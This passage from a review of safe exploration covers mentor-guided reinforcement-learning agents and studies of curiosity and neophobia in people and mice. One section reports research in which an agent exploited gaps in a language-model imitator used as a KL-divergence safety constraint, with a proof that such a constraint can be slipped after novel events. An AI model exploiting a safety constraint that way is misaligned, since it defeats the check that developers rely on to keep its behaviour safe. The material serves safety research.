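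The limit on the agent's extra risk shrinks at the same rate but also contains a logarithm. With L = 1, two dimensions and the simplest kind of policy class, the limit is above 100% at a million steps and about 28% at a trillion. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

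### When the mentor is not safe

All these guarantees depend on the mentor. If a mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on each step, it has only a 37% chance of getting through a million steps without one, and an agent that does nearly as well as the mentor will not be much safer. Plaut and colleagues want high-stakes applications to have a mentor that is almost always safe. If there isn't one, they write, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether".

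Kosoy's conditions are also demanding because they require the adviser to act safely in every state, including states it would never have reached alone. For example, a good driver may not meet them if asked to take over in the middle of a skid.

These designs do ask less of the mentor than a system in which a person watches the agent and blocks dangerous actions, because a mentor who acts needs to know only one safe thing to do. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without being able to recognise it as dangerous. A pilot might never enter a certain odd series of autopilot commands, but might see nothing wrong with it if the agent proposed it.

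### When a new situation looks familiar

The algorithm from the follow-up needs an exact measure of how far the current situation is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. If a detector misses 1% of 10,000 unfamiliar situations, the agent acts without help in 100 of them. If acting without help carries a 1% risk of death each time, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving all 100.

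A designer might try to do without both the detector and the mentor by training a model to imitate the mentor and letting the agent depart only slightly from the imitation. This method penalises the agent by the relative entropy between its behaviour and the imitator's, which measures how much evidence an observer would expect to see that the agent, rather than the imitator, is acting. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) report in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all leading language models of the time used a version of this method.

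The method gives poor protection in new situations if the imitator is a good Bayesian predictor. Such an imitator is uncertain about what the mentor would do there, so it has to assign some probability to actions the mentor would never take. If it assigns one of them a probability of 1 in 1,000, taking that action adds only about 10 bits to the agent's total lifetime penalty.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that after any simple event that has never happened before, some policy can earn almost the highest possible reward while incurring only a small total penalty. The limit on this penalty depends on the length of the description needed for the event and the agent's goal, not directly on how much data the imitator learned from. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have yet to happen, and that number falls extremely slowly. They note that makers of self-driving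 cars still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite having enormous datasets.

They also trained an agent against a language model that served as the imitator. The agent exploited simple behaviours that the imitator hadn't ruled out, with results that they call bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but they couldn't test it because it is too hard to compute exactly.

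### When the agent acts on what it has learned

An agent that leaves all exploring to its mentor may still enter a trap while trying to earn reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that poor generalisation could lead to the agent's destruction at other times. When it isn't deferring, Mentee acts like the Bayes-optimal agent in the hall, so at a discount factor of 0.9 it would enter without looking if it gave the good room a probability of 90%. This would not count as exploring, because entering is the action with the highest expected reward.

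The pessimistic agent has some protection here because it judges all its own actions by the worst case. But its guarantee covers only events that have never happened. Once the mentor has driven through a crowd without an accident, there is a precedent for driving through a crowd, so the guarantee no longer stops the agent from doing it. With a high enough β, the guarantee would still cover driving through a crowd at twice the speed, since that has never happened.

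Kosoy's agent takes an action only if the adviser might take it under every remaining hypothesis. The agent permanently drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, so it may drop the true one. The regret bound includes a term for this risk, proportional to the threshold multiplied by the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, the designer has to set the threshold at 0.01% to limit the average chance of dropping the true one to 1%. A lower threshold makes this mistake rarer, but the agent then has to keep asking the adviser for longer before it can rule anything out.

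## Curiosity, neophobia and ambiguity aversion in people and animals

People and animals also have to decide whether to try things that might kill them. In experiments, they seek out the unknown in some situations and avoid it in others, and the same individual can do both within a few minutes.

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of exploration. In *directed exploration*, a learner favours options it knows little about, as if uncertainty added a bonus to their value. In *random exploration*, the learner's choices become noisier, so it sometimes picks an option that looks worse. *Neophobia* is the avoidance of anything new, and *ambiguity aversion* is a preference for gambles with known odds over those with unknown odds.

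### Exploring when mistakes are cheap

In an ordinary bandit task, it is hard to tell whether people explore on purpose. They mostly play the machines they like, so the machines they know least about are usually the ones that seemed worst. Robert Wilson and colleagues separated familiarity from reward in 2014 with the *horizon task*, which they gave to 31 students at Princeton.

Each student played 320 short games with two slot machines. A machine's payouts, between 1 and 100 points, varied around an average that stayed the same throughout the game. The computer dictated the first four plays. In some games the student had to play one machine once and the other three times, and in other games each machine twice. The student then had either one free choice or six, and knew from the start how many. With only one free choice, the student had no reason to learn about the less familiar machine,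 because they couldn't use the information later.

Wilson and colleagues analysed only the first free choice, since after that the students' own decisions affected what they knew. Apart from a term for preferring the left or right machine, their model gives the probability of choosing the less familiar machine, A, as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B + α)/σ))

R_A and R_B are the average payouts the student has seen from the two machines. The information bonus α measures directed exploration in points, and σ measures the noise in the student's choices. Suppose the bonus is zero and A has averaged 10 points more than B. A student with a σ of 5 picks A 88% of the time, and one with a σ of 10 picks A only 73% of the time.

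With six choices left, students picked the less familiar machine half the time even when its average so far was 8 points lower. In the longer games, 25 of the 30 students in the analysis had a higher information bonus and 28 made noisier choices. The students explored more than an optimal player, who would have a smaller information bonus and add no noise. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the noise may partly make up for a badly judged bonus.

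Some people may like or dislike uncertainty whether or not they can learn from it. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that the short games, which have one free choice, control for this. Only the change in behavior between short and long games counts as exploration.

*Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration* (2018) reached a similar conclusion by comparing people with two families of algorithms. UCB1 and similar algorithms shift a learner's choices towards the less certain option. Posterior sampling and related methods make choices less sensitive to differences in reward when uncertainty is high. People showed both effects in two experiments, and a hybrid of the two kinds of algorithm fitted their choices best.

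Later work suggests that directed and random exploration rely on partly different processes. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, magnetic stimulation of an area at the front of the brain affected directed but not random exploration. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* found that how strongly people discount future rewards is related only to directed exploration. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* (2025) reports less random exploration in older adults.

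Rats that played a spatial version of the horizon task also explored in a directed way. But they explored less when they had more choices ahead of them, which is the opposite of what people do.

Nobody in these studies could lose more than some points or a treat. The results show that people are curious, even somewhat too curious, when mistakes do little harm, but not how they would act if one of the machines might kill them.

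### Novelty and dopamine

Dopamine is a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others. Many of these cells become more active when a reward is better than expected, and the brain appears to use this signal to learn. Some also respond to new things that have brought no reward. Sham Kakade and Peter Dayan proposed an explanation in 2002. *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction* (Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues, 2022) describes their explanation as treating the response to novelty as optimism about a possible reward.

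If a learner received extra reward for every new thing, it might settle for collecting that reward. A *shaping bonus* avoids this problem because it is a high initial estimate of the new thing's value that experience corrects, like the optimistic initial values in bandit problems.

People's choices show signs of a novelty bonus. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, participants whose choices implied a larger bonus had stronger bonus-related activity in the midbrain and in part of the striatum, a deep region that receives much of the brain's dopamine.

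But dopamine doesn't respond to novelty in the same way throughout the striatum. Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, measured it in two parts of the striatum in mice. In the ventral striatum, dopamine responded only to rewards and to cues the mice had learned to associate with them, so new cues had no effect at first. In the tail of the striatum, new cues produced a strong response straight away, and so did unpleasant and neutral events. This makes it hard to interpret every dopamine response to novelty as hope of a reward.

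*Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* proposes, based on recordings and simulations, that the dopamine response to novelty may also represent how uncertain the animal is. The simulated learners explored well, but this shows only that a brain could use the signal this way, not that it does.

### Known and unknown odds

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each with 100 balls. The first contains 50 red and 50 black balls. The second also contains only red and black balls, but in unknown proportions. When the prize is for drawing a red ball, many people prefer to draw from the first urn. They still prefer it when the prize is for drawing a black ball.

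No single estimate of what is in the second urn can justify both choices. Someone who prefers the first urn when betting on red must think that the chance of red in the second is below one half. If they also prefer the first urn when betting on black, they must think the same about black, but the two chances have to add up to 1.

Ellsberg gathered these answers informally and did not run a controlled experiment. He suggested that people combine their best estimate of the odds with the worst odds they consider reasonable:

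ρ × (best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (worst case)

where ρ is their confidence in the estimate. Suppose someone's best estimate for either colour is 50%, their worst case is 20%, and ρ is one half. A bet on either colour from the second urn is then worth 35% of the prize to them, compared with 50% for the first urn.

This preference may do no harm in a single bet, but it does when there is something to learn. Suppose the second urn is equally likely to be 80% red or 80% black, and a player makes two bets, putting the ball back after the first draw. Two bets on the first urn win once on average. If the player uses the second urn instead, and makes the second bet on the colour drawn first, that bet wins 68% of the time, for an average of 1.18 wins across both bets.

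A person can therefore reasonably avoid unknown odds in a single bet and seek them out in a series of bets. The students in the horizon task chose the option they knew less about more often when they had more choices left.

Ambiguity, where the odds are unknown, also affects choices differently from *risk*, where the odds are known but the results vary widely. In a related experiment, thirty students chose between two wheels of fortune, for either one spin or five. One wheel hid four of its numbers and revealed each one only after stopping on it. Students explored to uncover the hidden numbers, whereas a wider spread of numbers made their choices more random and less sensitive to which wheel paid more.

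People may also avoid uncertainty because they have too much of it to handle. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, participants explored simulated tables to learn about them. They usually chose the table they knew less about, but when they were very uncertain about both, they chose the more familiar one. They decided faster this way and gathered information more slowly, but learned just as well. This kind of avoidance is unrelated to danger, so a preference for the familiar is not always a sign of fear.

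Some individuals consistently seek uncertainty, while others avoid it. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks*, published in July 2025, found that these tendencies can carry over from one task to another. But they weren't related to people's scores on personality and psychiatric questionnaires, so we can't yet assume that someone who is cautious in such a task is an anxious person.

### Higher stakes and the option to inspect

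In 2018, Eric Schulz and colleagues studied how people search for high rewards among many options when they must avoid any that give less than a set threshold. Neighbouring options gave similar rewards. The algorithm that best described participants' behaviour tries an option only if it can infer from nearby results that the option is safe, much as SafeOpt does. People became more cautious when the task was riskier, but the way they generalised from one option to its neighbours hardly changed.

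Outside the laboratory, people can often investigate a danger before they accept or refuse it. In *Parsing the Role of the Hippocampus in Approach–Avoidance Conflict*, participants could accept a gamble that might contain a "bomb", reject it, or explore it first. A model that assigned a value to each of the three actions explained their choices well. Exploring involved areas of the frontal and parietal cortex and the striatum, whereas avoiding bad outcomes involved the front of the hippocampus. This suggests that exploring a gamble is more than accepting it hesitantly.

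### Mice and a new object

Researchers can't explain odds to animals, so they often study animals' attitude to the unknown by giving them something new. Akiti and colleagues filmed 26 mice in a large open arena. After giving the mice two days to get used to the arena, the researchers put a new object in it and used software to track each mouse's nose and tail.

In the first ten minutes, every mouse approached the object with its nose forward and its tail behind, and then retreated. Akiti and colleagues interpret this posture as risk assessment. Some mice later approached with their tails exposed, which the researchers interpret as engagement with the object. Others never did so on the first day.

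These differences between mice were stable. The time a mouse spent near the object on the first day correlated at 0.87 with the time it spent there on the second day, and at 0.66 with the time on the fourth. The first-day time had no clear relation to how long the mouse had spent in the same area before the object was there, so the differences seem to reflect the mouse's reaction to the object.

Akiti and colleagues compared nine mice that met a new object with nine that met an object they already knew but didn't expect to find there. At first, both groups kept their tails behind them. The mice with the familiar object soon began to expose their tails and spent more time near it. Surprise alone was enough to make a mouse check for danger, but mice stayed cautious for longer around an unfamiliar object.

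The tail of the striatum appears to be partly responsible for mice's avoidance of new objects. Menegas and colleagues had found strong responses to new cues there, and when Akiti and colleagues recorded dopamine there in 15 mice, those with the largest responses to a new object spent the least time near it. In 17 other mice, Akiti and colleagues destroyed the dopamine cells that lead to this area. These mice spent more time near a new object than 17 mice given a sham procedure, and exposed their tails to it more often.

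To explain these results, Akiti and colleagues reverse the idea of a shaping bonus. In their model, a mouse initially guesses how dangerous the object is from how physically striking it is. With each visit, the mouse learns to expect this danger earlier in its approach, so its sense of threat near the object at first increases, even though nothing bad happens. If the mouse keeps visiting, it discovers that the object is harmless and its fear fades. But if its sense of threat rises above a certain level before then, it stays away and learns nothing more.

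Akiti and colleagues argue that such a guess can save an animal's life, because death or serious injury would prevent it from learning. The object in the experiment was harmless, so the timid mice were mistaken, but the experiment can't show how often their caution would protect them in a field with snakes.

### A mouse as a cautious planner

*Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration* (Shen and Dayan, 2025) explains the behaviour of the same 26 mice differently. It models each mouse as a Bayes-adaptive planner, which takes into account how its beliefs will change as it learns, and makes the planner averse to bad outcomes.

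1. The mouse is in a safe "nest", which stands for everywhere away from the object. It can stay there, approach the object cautiously or approach it confidently. A visit lasts two to four steps.
2. The mouse believes that a predator may detect it during a visit, although there is none. If the predator does, the mouse may die, and this is more likely during a confident visit.
3. Visiting the object satisfies the mouse's curiosity. Confident visits do this faster, because the mouse can pay more attention to the object.
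4. The mouse plans up to five steps ahead and chooses the best action, giving extra weight to bad outcomes. It then updates its beliefs and plans again.

The perceived danger grows with the length of a visit. Shen and Dayan write the probability that the predator detects the mouse at step τ as

h_τ = 1 − (1 − θ₂)(1 − θ₃) … (1 − θ_τ)

where each θ is the additional danger of staying for that step. If every θ is 20%, this probability is 20% at the second step, 36% at the third and 49% at the fourth. It returns to its starting level once the mouse is back in the nest, so the mouse has a reason to make several short visits instead of one long one.

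The mouse doesn't know the θs and learns about them from visits on which nothing happens. How fast it learns depends on how firmly it held its first belief. Suppose two mice start with an estimate of 25% for θ₂, one as if it had seen one detection in four visits, and the other as if it had seen ten in 40. After ten safe visits, the first mouse's estimate is 1/14, or about 7%, while the second's is still 10/50, or 20%.

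A safe short visit also makes long visits seem less dangerous, because θ₂ is part of the danger of every longer visit. But it gives no information about θ₃ or θ₄, so a mouse that never stays for more than two steps can't find out whether the later steps are safe.

Curiosity works like a pool, G, that drains while the mouse is at the object and slowly refills:

G(t + 1) = the smaller of (1 − ω) G(t) + f and G₀

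Here ω is the share that the mouse uses up on each step at the object, f is the amount that returns per step, and G₀ is the full pool. The refilling represents forgetting, or the possibility that the object has changed. Shen and Dayan chose this rule because an exact Bayesian calculation would take much more computation.

The model represents the mouse's aversion to bad outcomes as a form of conditional value at risk, in which the mouse considers only the worst share α of outcomes. A mouse with an α of 1 averages over all outcomes, and a lower α means more caution. When the mouse plans its next step, it can multiply the probability of a bad result by up to 1/α. With an α of one half, it treats a 10% chance of detection as 20%.

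Shen and Dayan sorted the mice into three groups and fitted the model to each mouse separately.

| Group | Mice | Behaviour towards the object | What the fitted model suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brave | 12 | Cautious at first, then confident, with fewer visits later | Beliefs that change easily, little fear of long visits, higher α |
| Intermediate | 5 | Cautious at first, then confident, with no later decline | In between |
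| Timid | 9 | Always cautious, with fewer visits later | Firm beliefs, more fear of long visits, lower α |

All the mice start cautiously because the possible danger outweighs the possible reward. A brave mouse soon becomes convinced the object is safe, so it stays longer and satisfies its curiosity quickly. It then visits less often because there is little left to discover. A timid mouse runs out of curiosity before it changes its mind about the danger. It goes back now and then as its curiosity returns, but only for short, cautious visits that do little to reassure it. Shen and Dayan call this "self-censoring".

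The model thus combines attraction to new things and fear of them in one animal. Shen and Dayan attribute the attraction to a form of optimism in the face of uncertainty, and the fear to the imagined predator. Which tendency prevails at a given moment depends on how much curiosity is left, how dangerous the object still seems, and whether a short, careful visit is possible.

The model also predicts that even the most timid mice would eventually approach with confidence, since all their evidence is reassuring. The experiment was too short to test this. Shen and Dayan expect that forcing a mouse to spend time at the object would speed this up.

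However, the good fit is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the model has nine adjustable numbers per mouse and Shen and Dayan fitted them to only four or five summary measures of the mouse's behaviour. They couldn't tell whether a timid mouse expects danger or is more averse to it. Models in which no mouse was averse to risk fitted equally well if the mice could start with different beliefs, but models in which all mice started with the same beliefs and differed only in risk aversion did not fit.

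Enough safe experience will correct a mouse's overly pessimistic beliefs, but a risk-averse mouse will remain careful even when it knows the true odds. Shen and Dayan suggest that a well-chosen series of environments could separate these two explanations for a mouse's caution.

Wild animals also inspect real predators. Shen and Dayan cite studies in which fish from waters with many predators approached a predator more often than other fish did, but kept further away and moved in larger groups. Adolescent gazelles inspected cheetahs more than adults did. A species may benefit from a mix of temperaments, because cautious individuals can learn by watching what happens to bold ones.

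### How a bad first experience can end learning

Avoidance can preserve a mistaken belief even in a learner that has no particular fear of the unknown. Jerker Denrell and James March called this the *hot stove effect* in 2001, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and never sits on a stove lid again, even a cold one.

Suppose a familiar option always pays 0.5, and a new option pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. The new option is better on average. A learner tries it and keeps choosing it as long as its average payout so far is at least 0.5. If the first try pays nothing, which happens 40% of the time, the learner goes back to the familiar option for good. The learner also does so if later bad luck brings the average below 0.5. In total, the learner has a two-thirds chance of abandoning the new option without ever finding out that it was better.

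The errors are lopsided because a learner that overrates the new option after good luck keeps choosing it and corrects the mistake from further results, while one that underrates it after bad luck stops choosing it and gets no further results. An observer might think the learner dislikes risk, when it is only repeating whatever has worked. Denrell and March argue that this works against new activities in particular, since people tend to do badly at something before they have practised it.

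They also show that slower learning reduces the bias. The table gives the share of learners in the example that eventually abandon the better option if they must first try it a minimum number of times.

| Minimum number of tries | Learners that abandon the better option |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 53% |
| 10 | 41% |

A patient learner also persists longer with options that really are bad. If each try carried a 5% risk of death, ten compulsory tries would kill about 40% of learners. Because of its rule, the cat misses some warm places to sit, but it also avoids a second burn.

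Like the cat, the timid mice stop collecting the evidence that would change their minds, but nothing bad ever happened to them at the object. In the hot stove effect, an unlucky result starts the avoidance, whereas in Shen and Dayan's model a pessimistic expectation is enough to start it.

Children seem less prone to this kind of mistake. Liquin and Gopnik (2021), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, used a task in which a player who avoids apparent losses comes to the wrong conclusion about what causes them. Preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the true rule better, even though they also expected exploring to bring losses. The losses were part of a game, so the study shows that boldness can help when nobody can get hurt.

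Much of a young child's real exploring is also fairly safe, because an adult is nearby. Shen and Dayan compare their mice with toddlers in an unfamiliar room, who venture out, return to a caregiver's leg and then go further next time. As the toddlers become more confident, they spend more time playing with toys and less time hesitantly watching them.

Cohen and colleagues point out that parents spend years trying to keep a child's surroundings safe to explore, so that the child can recover from almost any mistake. Parents can accept a broken arm, but not a broken neck. By the time they step back, the child should have learned enough never to mistake a deadly unknown for a harmless one. Cohen and colleagues offer this as an analogy, without evidence from child development, and suggest that artificial agents may need a theory of "parenting" too.
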